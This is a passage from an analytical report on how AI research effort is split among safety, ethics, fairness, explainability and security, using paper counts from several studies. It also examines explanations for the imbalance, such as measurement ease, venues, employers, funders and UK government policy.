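Both projects also have a class for truthfulness, reliability and explainability. It includes the robustness of narrow systems, estimates of a model's uncertainty and many methods for explaining an output after the fact. Neither the paper by Silva and Oduro nor the tracker's summary gives a total for this class, though it covers several of the main areas of assurance.

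Silva and Oduro compared their classification with that of Roytburg and Miller. Of the 4,317 papers that both pairs classified, Silva and Oduro put about 830 in the reliability class. Roytburg and Miller had treated about 583 of these as safety, 153 as explainability and 94 as ethics. Reliability and explainability therefore have at least about 830 papers at the ten conferences, more than the 761 on interpretability. The total is probably much higher, because the 830 include only papers that Roytburg and Miller had selected as relevant to safety or ethics, and their corpus lacks the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML.

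Explainability research is spread across four classes, so it can look almost absent to a reader who sees only the table of ethics subjects. That table lists 31 papers in six years on explanations for affected people, such as telling a refused applicant that her debts were the reason. Of the 344 shared papers that Roytburg and Miller label as explainability, about 153 are in the reliability class, 66 in safety, 63 in ethics and 62 in general machine learning.

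### Stanford HAI's counts by property

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), the chapter of the AI Index that supplied the 14 dimensions, counts explainability papers directly. It uses keywords to find papers at six conferences (AAAI, AIES, FAccT, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS) and reports them under four headings.

| Heading | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Share of 2025 responsible-AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
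| Security and safety | 276 | 521 | 641 | 42% |
| Fairness and bias | 212 | 408 | 462 | 30% |
| Transparency and explainability | 393 | 355 | 405 | 27% |
| Privacy and data governance | 213 | 186 | 248 | 16% |
| Papers, each counted once | 992 | 1,278 | 1,521 | |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one paper can count under several headings. The 1,521 papers from 2025 account for 1,756 entries in the four rows.

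The number of responsible-AI papers has increased every year since 2019, when there were 329. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025), the previous year's chapter, reported a 28.8% rise, from 992 to 1,278. The next rise was smaller, at 19%, or 243 papers. Transparency and explainability had the most papers of any area in 2023 but ranked third by 2025, although its number of papers rose slightly.

Stanford HAI describes security and safety as the fastest-growing area. It added the most papers between 2024 and 2025, with an increase of 120, but privacy grew faster in percentage terms, by 33% against 23%, from a much smaller base. Part of privacy's rise was a recovery from a 13% fall the year before. Changes this large in a single year are a reason to be careful with any trend drawn from two editions of the index.

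The 641 papers on security and safety are fewer than the tracker's 744 on safety alone in 2025, which come from only three of the six conferences. Interpretability is a likely explanation, because it is the tracker's largest safety subject but a keyword search may well place it under transparency and explainability. The two rows together have 1,046 entries, enough to include the tracker's 744 papers.

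The overall shares are harder to reconcile. According to Stanford HAI, responsible AI has stayed at around 8% of papers at the four general conferences since 2019. In the count by Silva and Oduro, safety and ethics together rose from 5.1% of papers in 2020 to 12.4% in 2025. They reached 10.6% even at the machine-learning and language conferences alone, excluding the reliability class. The rise in Silva and Oduro's count suggests that AI researchers are turning towards these problems, while Stanford HAI's steady share suggests that the conferences have simply grown.

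The keyword search probably misses some of the growth. It identified only 67% of the 2025 papers at FAccT and 55% of those at AIES, two conferences on fairness, accountability, ethics and society. The four headings have no obvious place for papers on data workers or copyright, for example, and authors may adopt new terms faster than the index adds them to its list. Work on older subjects, such as explaining image classifiers, may also have shrunk as a share of the conferences while language-model safety expanded. That would keep the total at 8% even if the search missed no papers.

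### Broad-sense safety

ETO has the largest corpus and a broad definition of safety, so its counts are much larger. Its latest data cover English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. Authors at US organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles, or 21% of the total, and authors at Chinese organisations to 6,772, or 12%. These percentages imply a total of about 56,000 safety articles.

ETO records 459,932 AI articles of all kinds with Chinese authors, which are 25% of the world's output, so there were about 1.8 million in total. Safety would then be about 3% of AI research. ETO's previous edition put the share at about 2%, but both percentages are rounded estimates, so the rise between editions is uncertain. National growth rates are better evidence that the share is rising. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of safety articles with US authors grew by 66%, while the number of all AI articles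 with US authors grew by 35%. For China, the figures are 365% and 119%.

Safety research in this sense is smaller than several other parts of the field. ETO counts more than 130,000 articles on large language models over the same years and nearly 200,000 on AI in medicine. Autonomy, which includes self-driving vehicles, has about 23,000, fewer than half as many as safety.

ETO's 3% is close to the 3.1% that narrow-sense safety has at the ten conferences only by coincidence, because ETO counts a wider range of work. Its earlier analysis, *The state of global AI safety research*, lists algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning among its clusters of safety papers, and all of these fall outside the narrow definition. A closer comparison is with Silva and Oduro's safety and ethics papers combined, minus privacy and governance, which ETO would usually leave out. These come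 to 5,221 papers, or 7.5%, before adding any from the reliability class. Broad-sense safety therefore seems to have at least twice as large a share of the ten conferences as of AI research in general, so using the conference figures to describe all AI research overstates how much of it concerns safety or ethics.

Roytburg and Miller also define safety broadly, but they count conference papers. Of their 102,329 papers, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both. Safety and ethics are almost equal, at 2.8% and 2.9%, whereas the other conference count has twice as many ethics papers as safety papers. The broad definition raises the safety total, but the corpus lacks the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, which lowers the total because 2025 had the most safety research. Roytburg and Miller describe ethics mainly in terms of fairness, accountability and transparency,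 so their count may omit some of the privacy papers that enlarge the other one.

### Concentration within fairness research

Many problems in an area can go unstudied even when it receives plenty of papers. In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) examined how research on AI bias is distributed across topics. They searched five publication databases and the FAccT proceedings for papers, followed citations to find more, and screened the results by hand. They kept 692 papers and assigned each to one of five topics.

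| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General fairness and ways to reduce bias | 319 | 46.1% |
| Language models and language processing | 151 | 21.8% |
| Health and clinical AI | 115 | 16.6% |
| Recommender systems | 69 | 10.0% |
| Graph-based methods | 38 | 5.5% |

Graph-based methods work on networks, such as a map of who knows whom. General fairness covers definitions and techniques that are not specific to one application, so it would probably include a method for equalising approval rates even if researchers tested it on loan data. The topics mix fields of application with types of system, and lending, hiring and policing have no heading of their own. Health, with 115 papers, is the only field of application whose share the table shows directly.

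The number of papers about tripled, from 53 in 2021 to 156 in 2025. Most of the increase came in 2022 and 2023, from papers on general fairness and language models, while the number on health stayed steady. The total then changed little, from 145 in 2023 to 154 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. Fairness research may have levelled off, but Stanford HAI recorded a 13% rise in fairness papers between 2024 and 2025.

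The 692 papers are also a small part of the area. Silva and Oduro found 1,778 fairness papers at ten conferences in a shorter period. The percentages for each topic therefore depend on which papers the search and hand screening included, and a search with more language-processing terms might well have raised the percentage in the second row.

The research is also concentrated in a few countries. First authors in the United States wrote 48.7% of all the papers and 58.3% of those on general fairness. First authors in China, the second-largest contributor overall, wrote 17.2% of the papers on language models but only 1.3% of those on general fairness. Citations are concentrated too. Half of all the papers have nine citations or fewer, but a few have so many that the mean is 93.5. The median is 13 for papers on general fairness and 2.5 for those on graph-based methods.

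Shrestha and colleagues argue that this concentration matters because researchers in other areas borrow definitions and tests from general fairness, and tests written by people in a few countries may not suit everyone. For example, direct eye contact suggests confidence in many Western settings but can seem disrespectful in Japan, so a rule about it that looks neutral in one place could penalise people in another. The argument is plausible, but the counts show only where fairness researchers work, not whether a method from one country fails in another.

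### No comparable count of security

None of these sources separates out research on the security of AI systems, such as protecting a model from theft or its training data from tampering. Stanford HAI combines security with safety. ETO has added pages on adversarial machine learning, AI in cybersecurity, AI in cyber defence and information privacy, but its announcement gives no totals for them, and the cybersecurity and cyber defence pages concern the use of AI to protect computers in general.

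The nearest figure from Silva and Oduro is the 549 papers on red-teaming and adversarial robustness, or 0.8% of their corpus. This count is too broad because much red-teaming of language models tests for harmful output, which concerns misuse. It is also incomplete because they put attacks on image classifiers and other narrow systems in their reliability class, which has no total.

Counts from machine-learning and ethics conferences are also likely to understate security research, even if the labels are perfect, because computer security has its own conferences. None of the ten conferences covered by Silva and Oduro or the six in the AI Index is devoted to security. Roytburg and Miller's 12 include one, on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

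### Areas, shares and definitions

Percentages in the following table can be ranked only against others from the same source and years. The AI Index percentages are shares of responsible-AI papers, and the others are shares of all papers in the corpus.

| Area | Papers | Share | Source and corpus | Years | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, narrow sense | 2,182 | 3.1% (6.4% in 2025) | Silva and Oduro, ten conferences | 2020–2025 | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems |
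| Safety, narrow sense | 2,328 | 4.2% (8.3% in 2026) | Tracker, three conferences | 2019–2026 | Advanced AI and misalignment |
| Safety, broad sense | About 56,000 | About 3% | ETO, English-language articles | 2019–2024 | Making systems work as intended with few side effects |
| Safety, broad sense | 2,874 | 2.8% | Roytburg and Miller, 12 conferences | 2020–2025 | Includes robustness and explainability in any system; excludes 609 papers that also match ethics terms |
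| Ethics | 4,226 | 6.1% (6.0% in 2025) | Silva and Oduro | 2020–2025 | Harms to people and groups, including privacy loss |
| Ethics | 2,959 | 2.9% | Roytburg and Miller | 2020–2025 | Mainly fairness, accountability and transparency; excludes the same 609 papers |
| Fairness | 1,778 | 2.6% | Silva and Oduro | 2020–2025 | Allocation, stereotypes and quality of service |
| Fairness | 462 | 30% | Stanford HAI, six conferences | 2025 | Keywords on fairness and bias |
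| Privacy | 976 | 1.4% | Silva and Oduro | 2020–2025 | Includes surveillance; excludes data extraction from language models |
| Privacy | 248 | 16% | Stanford HAI | 2025 | Includes data governance |
| Explainability | 405 | 27% | Stanford HAI | 2025 | Includes transparency |
| Interpretability | 761 | 1.1% | Silva and Oduro | 2020–2025 | How models represent information or reason |
| Reliability and explainability | At least 830 | At least 1.2% | Silva and Oduro | 2020–2025 | Robustness, uncertainty and explanation in narrow or deployed models |
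| Auditing | 178 | 0.3% | Silva and Oduro | 2020–2025 | Audit methods and audits of algorithms, where these are the main subject |
| Security and safety together | 641 | 42% | Stanford HAI | 2025 | Keywords on either subject |
| Security alone | No comparable count | — | — | — | — |

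## Why do some areas receive more research than others?

Researchers have offered five main explanations for the uneven counts. Some areas are easier to measure, some suit the large conferences better, companies and universities choose different subjects, safety and ethics researchers form separate communities, and funders and governments favour certain risks. Most of the evidence is correlational, such as two things rising in the same year. None of the main studies makes the kind of comparison that could show a cause, such as between similar researchers who did and did not receive a grant. The closest evidence of a cause comes from researchers who explain their own choices.

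### Ease of measurement

An engineer can test a language model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with automatic scoring, without recruiting anyone. A study of how the model affects its users needs participants, ethical approval and time. If researchers prefer the easier kind of study, they will publish more papers on problems that show up in automatic scores than on problems that show up only in people's lives.

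Silva and Oduro recorded the methods and evidence that each abstract mentions. A paper could count in several rows.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Human studies | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Evidence from systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
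| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The percentages for human studies correspond to about 24 safety papers and 440 ethics papers. Abstracts may leave out small user studies, so the true figures are probably somewhat higher in both areas.

The table does not show whether cheap methods attract researchers to a subject or whether the subject determines the method. For example, an interpretability researcher who studies how a network stores facts has no reason to recruit participants. Interpretability makes up 35% of safety papers, and only 2% of the interpretability papers mention harm to people.

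*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Respondents rated how much various barriers had kept them from studying people, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3, lack of participants 1.8 and worries about career damage 0.9. One interviewee lost a grant and had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people work with AI. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another reason for avoiding participants, according to a third interviewee, is that companies update models so often that a study may describe a version nobody uses any more.

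These answers are better evidence of a cause than the counts, but they mainly explain why studies of people are rare everywhere. Bo and colleagues found no significant difference between disciplines in the effect of time, funding or access to participants, so these constraints alone do not explain why safety has so many fewer studies of people than ethics. The disciplines did differ in training and habit. Technical researchers rated uncertainty about methods at 1.9 on average, against 0.9 for researchers who study AI in its social setting, and rated a preference for existing data at 1.7, against 0.7.

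The type of risk also affected their judgements. Respondents rated how useful different methods would be for studying four risks, including the erosion of people's skills and human extinction. For a serious present-day risk, researchers who study social settings rated human methods 0.74 points above methods such as automated benchmarks. The advantage was 0.33 points smaller for future risks. It was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers, who therefore still favoured human methods for serious present risks by about 0.4 points. Much narrow-sense safety research concerns systems that do not exist yet and so have no users to interview.

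The survey has a selection bias because Bo and colleagues recruited mainly attendees of a conference on safe and ethical AI. They also acknowledge that those who agreed to be interviewed were probably already interested in studying people. Machine-learning researchers as a whole might well be less enthusiastic.

Popularity can also make an area easier to measure. Once many researchers work on fairness in lending, some of them publish data sets and scoring code, which make later papers easier to produce. But ease of measurement alone isn't enough to attract a lot of research. A computer can check automatically whether an AI agent has broken into a test system, yet tests for dangerous capabilities such as hacking account for only 11 of Silva and Oduro's safety papers.

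Researchers who rely on automated measurement can miss failures. Bo and colleagues point to explainable AI, where researchers built many methods on the assumption that explanations help people make better decisions. Later experiments with users found that explanations can lead people to rely too much on a system and make worse decisions.

### Publication venues

In Silva and Oduro's corpus, safety papers are spread across the conferences almost exactly as the conferences' sizes would predict. The seven conferences on machine learning and language published 97.1% of the safety papers and 97.5% of all papers. The three conferences on ethics and society published only 63 safety papers, but these made up 3.7% of their papers, compared with 3.1% at the other seven. The small number is therefore not evidence that safety researchers avoid the ethics conferences.

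Ethics research is distributed unusually across conferences. About a third of ethics papers appear at the three ethics conferences, where they make up roughly 85% of the programme. The rest appear at the large conferences, whose share of ethics papers rose from 60% in 2020–2022 to 68% in 2023–2025.

The size of a conference limits how fast an area can grow there. In 2025 the three ethics conferences accepted 459 papers in total, while the other seven accepted 19,701. The ethics conferences could not have fitted that year's 1,282 safety papers, so safety research needed the large conferences to grow. But conference size does not explain why safety used more of this space than ethics. The large conferences were also open to ethics researchers, yet ethics made up only 4.2% of their papers in 2025, compared with 6.4% for safety.

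The conferences also differ in the kind of ethics research they publish. At NeurIPS and ICML, almost half of the ethics papers concern privacy. At FAccT and AIES, the papers are spread across governance, participation and accountability, which the machine-learning conferences rarely cover. A privacy paper can present an algorithm and report how much accuracy is lost, and machine-learning reviewers may prefer this to an account of how a city council bought an AI system.

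The link between venue and subject is so far unexplained. Reviewers may reject papers on governance, or authors may never submit them. Acceptance rates for each subject would help distinguish these possibilities, but Silva and Oduro collected only accepted papers. The survey by Bo and colleagues provides a little evidence that reviewers aren't the main obstacle, at least for studies of people, because respondents rated the effect on publication at only 1.0 out of 4. However, one interviewee who works on AI theory found that the publishing norms of her two fields were incompatible.

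### Employers

Companies that sell language models have different reasons to publish research than universities do. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared 9,439 papers on generative AI, published from January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, a public index of research. They added papers from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI because the index omits work that companies publish only on their own sites.

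The researchers used keywords and then a language model to select 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, a broad category that includes bias, privacy and governance. A language model assigned each paper to one of eight subjects. They divided credit for joint papers by authorship, so if two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. On this measure, the universities produced 438 safety and reliability papers and the companies 255. Safety and reliability made up about one in six of the companies' papers on generative AI and one in eight of the universities', so the companies did not neglect the field as a whole.

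The companies concentrated on alignment and testing, and published more on both over the period. Strauss and colleagues classify alignment as work done before a company releases a model to its users. Testing research also mostly concerns models before release. When Strauss and colleagues had two language models sort the testing papers, only about 15–35% dealt substantively with systems in use. Company research on bias declined, and the study reports that only universities now give the subject attention.

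They also searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight risky uses or effects of deployed systems. The last column below is the number of university papers divided by the number of company papers.

| Subject | Universities | Companies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
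| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |
| All generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |

A ratio above 2.3 means that companies wrote less on the subject than their overall output would predict. They wrote much less on misinformation and medicine, and more on factual and coding errors, which customers notice immediately. This fits the idea that companies study the faults that make a product harder to sell. But hospitals and banks are also customers, so commercial interest does not clearly predict the low numbers for medicine and finance. Universities may find medicine easier to study because many have medical schools. The search words also affect the results, since the medical list included "hospital" and "clinician" but not "patient".

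The universities and the companies also both publish little on the eight subjects, which together account for about 6% of the universities' papers and 4% of the companies'. The difference between the two groups is small by comparison, so whatever keeps researchers away from deployed systems affects both.

Strauss and colleagues suggest three causes. Companies may avoid publishing evidence of harm because claimants could use it in court. Concern about existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity, leads researchers to look for danger inside the model instead of in its use. Companies also hold the records of how people use their systems, and outsiders can rarely see them, which would explain why universities publish so little on deployment. Strauss and colleagues give examples of all three, such as lawsuits over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves,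 but do not test any against the data.

The classification may also exaggerate the shift away from bias. It allowed only one subject per paper, and Strauss and colleagues observe that companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality, which developers shape before release, so a paper on bias could count as alignment. Companies may also leave some research unpublished. Google DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, possibly because it wanted to keep its findings from competitors.

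Companies can influence universities through grants too. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers at ten AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public bodies and non-profit organisations funded about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022. These figures are lower bounds because papers do not always name their funders, but the figures make it unlikely that companies directly fund most of the field.

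Company-funded papers attract more attention. Gnewuch and Ruas classed 12% of them as highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with no funding. A few influential company papers could therefore shape what unfunded researchers study next. Companies may instead be funding researchers who already work on popular subjects.

A smaller study suggests that fairness research depends more on universities. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) reviewed 95 studies and found that 82 had only academic authors, while the other 13 had authors from both universities and companies. The review does not show why. Companies might avoid the subject, or they might test their products for fairness and keep the results private.

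Social media research is a useful comparison because its industry ties are stronger. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found such ties in 49% of published research. They were common in studies of why users share misinformation and rare in studies of how platforms themselves work, which are more likely to reveal harm that the companies cause. There were nearly twice as many papers on sharing misinformation as on how platforms work. Even so, the researchers write that they cannot definitively show that the funding redirected attention.

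### Separate communities

Safety and ethics researchers disagree about priorities. Some ethics researchers argue that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from work on current harms. Some engineers reply that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a model. Roytburg and Miller examined whether the two groups also work separately.

Roytburg and Miller built a co-authorship network from 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. Each point is an author, and a line joins any two who have written a paper together. The more papers two authors share, the shorter the line between them. The researchers excluded authors with only one paper, which reduced the network from 20,690 people to 4,564. They placed each author on the safety or ethics side according to the terms in that author's papers.

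Lines between authors on the same side made up 83.1% of the total, compared with the half or so that would be expected if authors chose partners without regard to side. Among the lines that involve a safety author, 73.5% lead to another safety author, and among those that involve an ethics author, 68.2% lead to another ethics author. Of every 100 lines, about 47 therefore join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 cross between the sides.

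Part of that gap comes from the way authors get their labels. Suppose Ana and Ben write a paper together on red-teaming, and each has also written one paper alone. The joint paper makes up half of each person's record, so they will tend to receive the same label even if their other work is very different. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they shuffled the labels or rearranged the links between authors. Both changes break the connection between shared papers and shared labels, so neither corrects for this effect. Labelling each pair using only the papers they wrote separately would correct for it.

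The labels also obscure that about half of the authors in the network (2,328) have used terms from both the safety and the ethics lists. Someone with only safety papers can't share a paper with someone who has only ethics papers, so every co-authorship link between the two labelled groups includes at least one author who has used both.

Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers to see how much the connections depend on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, appear in 58% of these chains. Roytburg and Miller then removed the authors with the most connections and measured the network again.

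| Authors removed | Lines within a side | Chains through the top 5% of authors | Same, with shuffled labels | Same, with rearranged lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.1% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 | 85.8% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 89.7% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Roytburg and Miller conclude that the connection between the fields is fragile, and the second column supports this. Removing 200 people, about 4% of the network, reduces the share of lines that cross between the fields from 17% to about 10%. The evidence from the chains is weaker. The share of chains that pass through the top 1% drops to zero after 100 removals, but the same happens in both artificial networks, because the top 1% is only 46 people and removing 100 leading authors takes out most or all of them. The share for the top 5% falls faster in the artificial networks than in the real one. Much of this dependence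 on a few people would exist in any network with a few very prolific authors.

The distance between safety and ethics authors is also modest. Within five steps, a chain of co-authors connects 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with the 21.5% Roytburg and Miller would expect if the labels were random. The share is only 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors, so an ethics author is slightly more likely to be connected to a safety author than to another ethics author. At seven steps, the difference between mixed pairs and pairs from the same side is no longer statistically significant.

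Separation could help explain why people stay with the subjects and methods they started with, but it cannot by itself explain why safety grew faster than ethics, since it affects both. Several researchers interviewed by Bo and colleagues described supervisors who discouraged research on people. One doctoral student planned to include social questions they cared about in a thesis that would look like ordinary AI research. Technical researchers also reported the least collaboration across disciplines. The interviews suggest how separation could keep people in their areas, but 17 are too few to show how common this is. The areas also overlap, as 77 of the 93 survey respondents identified with more than one.

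### Safety organisations and their funders

A small number of organisations and donors specialise in narrow-sense safety, and they may have paid for its growth. The creators of the public tracker of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS tested this by searching the author affiliations and acknowledgements in the safety papers for a list of such organisations, training programmes and funders. They used a language model to check each match.

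In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a tie to a listed organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable text had one, or 16%. The yearly number of papers rose by 945 between those years, and about 800 of the additional papers (85%) had no recorded tie. The search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, but correcting for this would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%. The 2019 share is unreliable because it rests on nine papers. Even so, the 2026 share alone shows that specialised organisations now account for a minority of the work.

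Companies do not dominate these papers either. Authors from Google DeepMind appear on 107 of the roughly 2,300 papers from all years, from OpenAI on 74 and from Anthropic on 51, which together is at most about 10%. Among charitable funders, Open Philanthropy is credited in 120 papers and the next most credited funder in 10.

Funders could still have influenced the other papers. A grant might pay for a benchmark that hundreds of unfunded researchers later use, or for the training of a student who then joins a university with no listed tie. The counts rule out only the simplest version of the funding explanation, that specialised funders pay for most of the growth.

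### Government priorities

Safety became a priority for governments in 2023, when the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit and launched its AI Safety Institute. The number of safety papers at the ten conferences Silva and Oduro studied more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, which they describe as consistent with accounts that date the institutional rise of safety to 2023.

The timing is weak evidence that governments caused the jump. Authors submit papers months before a conference meets, so some of the 2024 papers must have been in progress before the summit in November 2023. The spread of chatbots over the same years is another possible cause.

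The papers' subjects suggest that the spread of chatbots explains the growth in research better than a change in politics does. If political concern had driven the growth, research on the risks that governments emphasise, such as biological weapons and loss of control, should have grown most. Companies' safety frameworks cover similar risks, and Silva and Oduro argue that these frameworks determine which evaluations people build and therefore which research gets funded and published. Yet only 28 papers in Silva and Oduro's corpus are on the subjects closest to those risks, and most of the growth was in interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training. Governments and companies may do the more sensitive work without publishing it, so political priorities may still have affected research as a whole.

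The UK government changed its priorities in 2025. DSIT (2025) announced on 14 February that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to Fortune (2025).

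People disagreed about how much had changed. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, told the press that it had focused on security from the start. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* describes the new remit as a significant departure from the original, and reports that the institute would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

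After the name change, the institute's work still went beyond protecting people from criminals. A government statement to Parliament on 24 February (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025) also refers to risks that come from the models themselves, without any malicious user. The remit therefore still included loss of control but no longer included discrimination.

A government can decide what its own institute studies, so the change of remit clearly affects that institute's research. The effect on university research is much less certain. Stanford HAI's keyword count of fairness papers rose by 13% between 2024 and 2025, but authors had written or started many of the 2025 papers before February. A decline could take several years to appear, and researchers in other countries may not respond to British policy.

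## What do the classifications leave out?

The classifications behind the paper counts leave out some work because of how they define the subject, just as the UK government excluded bias by changing its institute's remit. They handle four things badly: harm to particular groups of people, safety research unrelated to extreme risks, the effects of one property on another, and work that depends on social context or appears outside the main conferences.

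### Whose harm counts

Silva and Oduro argue that the narrow definition of AI safety determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe. They draw on Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican philosopher and novelist, who argued in a 2003 essay that modern Western thought treats the white middle-class man as if he were humanity in general. It treats other people, and Black people above all, as less than fully human, which helped Europeans justify slavery and colonialism.

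Applied to AI, the argument has four steps:

1. AI safety researchers say that they want to protect humanity from catastrophe.
2. Their dominant definition covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and leaves racism and other discrimination to AI ethics.
3. Racism against Black people has had catastrophic effects, so severity cannot explain where the definition draws the line.
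4. The line therefore depends on who suffers.

The third step is the most open to question. The definition sorts harms that AI systems could cause, but the catastrophes in Wynter's essay happened centuries before computers. Someone could accept her account of history and still believe that an engineered virus would do more damage than a biased loan model. Silva and Oduro reply that AI systems continue the older harm. One of their examples is a health algorithm, already in use, that referred too few Black patients for care.

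They also quote an opposing view from Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks. Tegmark told an interviewer that once people are extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". His claim is true if extinction happens, so the disagreement is partly about how likely extinction is and partly about whether work on one problem takes money and attention from the other.

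The label has practical consequences. AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds at which the company must act, usually for weapons, hacking and loss of control. Most have no threshold for a model that works worse for Black users or puts them at a disadvantage in housing or employment. Silva and Oduro identify two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", which triggers a review by an ethics committee, and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

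### How often safety papers mention people and race

To test their argument, Silva and Oduro recorded whether each abstract mentions harm to people or social groups, even in one sentence. They found that 246 of 2,182 safety papers (11%) and 3,286 of 4,226 ethics papers (78%) did. Safety's share hardly changed as the area grew, from 10.6% in 2020–2022 to 11.3% in 2023–2025, but it varies widely by subject.

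| Safety subject | Papers | Share that mention harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing and third-party evaluation | 13 | 46% |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | 91 | 26% |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 22% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 17% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 8% |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 7% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5% |
| Interpretability | 761 | 2% |

Interpretability lowers the average, but without it the share would still be only about 16%.

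Part of the gap between safety and ethics follows from the definitions. Silva and Oduro define ethics as research on harms that AI causes to people and groups, so most ethics papers will mention such harm. In both areas, they don't count an abstract as mentioning harm to people if it refers only to catastrophic risk or "harmful content". A paper on how to stop a chatbot from explaining nerve agents could therefore be left out. They report that 37% of safety abstracts describe no harm at all, so roughly half describe some harm that the rule excludes. The 11% of safety abstracts that do count shows how often researchers say who might get hurt, but is weak evidence about whom their work protects.

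Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and six of those mention it only as an attribute in a data set. Of the other two, one presents a method for interpreting image generators and applies it to bias, and the other uses Indigenous ideas about knowledge to discuss the control of advanced AI. No safety abstract mentions Black communities.

These figures also depend partly on the definitions. Silva and Oduro put research on social bias in language models under ethics unless a paper treats the bias mainly as a safety problem, so most work on racial bias could never count as safety. They acknowledge that this makes part of their result true by construction, and rest their argument on three measures that they describe as independent of the class label:

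- How often safety papers mention race at all, which is the figure of 8 in 2,182.
- Which vocabulary abstracts use for racial harm. Of the 254 papers that focus on race, 245 describe the harm in the language of ethics, three use the language of safety or of both, and six use neither.
- Where researchers publish work on race. The three ethics conferences published 139 of the 254 papers (55%).

The first measure is less independent than they suggest, because the rules had already moved most papers on racial bias out of the safety class. It still has some value, since a red-teaming study or a test of harmful output can stay in the safety class even if it covers bias. Yet none of the 91 papers on harm evaluations covers race substantially.

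The vocabulary measure is better, but the language model that assessed the wording was also given each paper's class, which could have influenced the result. Place of publication is the most independent measure. By this measure, research on race is more concentrated in the ethics conferences than ethics research in general, only 34% of which was published there. This measure still omits any work on race that the first stage classified under reliability or general machine learning.

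Research on the side effects of safety tools is a clearer example. Several papers from 2020 to 2025 found that toxicity filters, like the one that blocked harmless messages in African American English, or the training that makes a model less harmful, put speakers of the dialect at a disadvantage. The papers presented this as an ethics problem, although a safety measure caused the harm.

The best reply to Silva and Oduro is that researchers divide their labour, and nearly all of the 254 papers on race appear under ethics. Safety abstracts may also leave out Black people because they rarely mention any people. Comparing how often they name women, children or other groups would test this, but the study recorded communities only for papers that focus on race. If safety papers seldom name anyone, the figures better support a criticism of research that looks only at models than Wynter's claim about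 whose harm counts.

Dividing research between two labels works less well when only one of them obliges a company to act. But Silva and Oduro do not propose moving research on race into safety as the field now defines it, and they list this interpretation of their results as a risk.

### Safety research beyond extreme risks

A narrow definition also leaves out engineers and computer scientists who study safety but have little interest in superintelligence. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews this wider literature. The authors searched Web of Science and Scopus, two indexes of peer-reviewed research, up to 1 November 2023. They found 2,666 papers that contained a term for AI, a form of "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with a stage in a system's life, such as "design" or "deploy".

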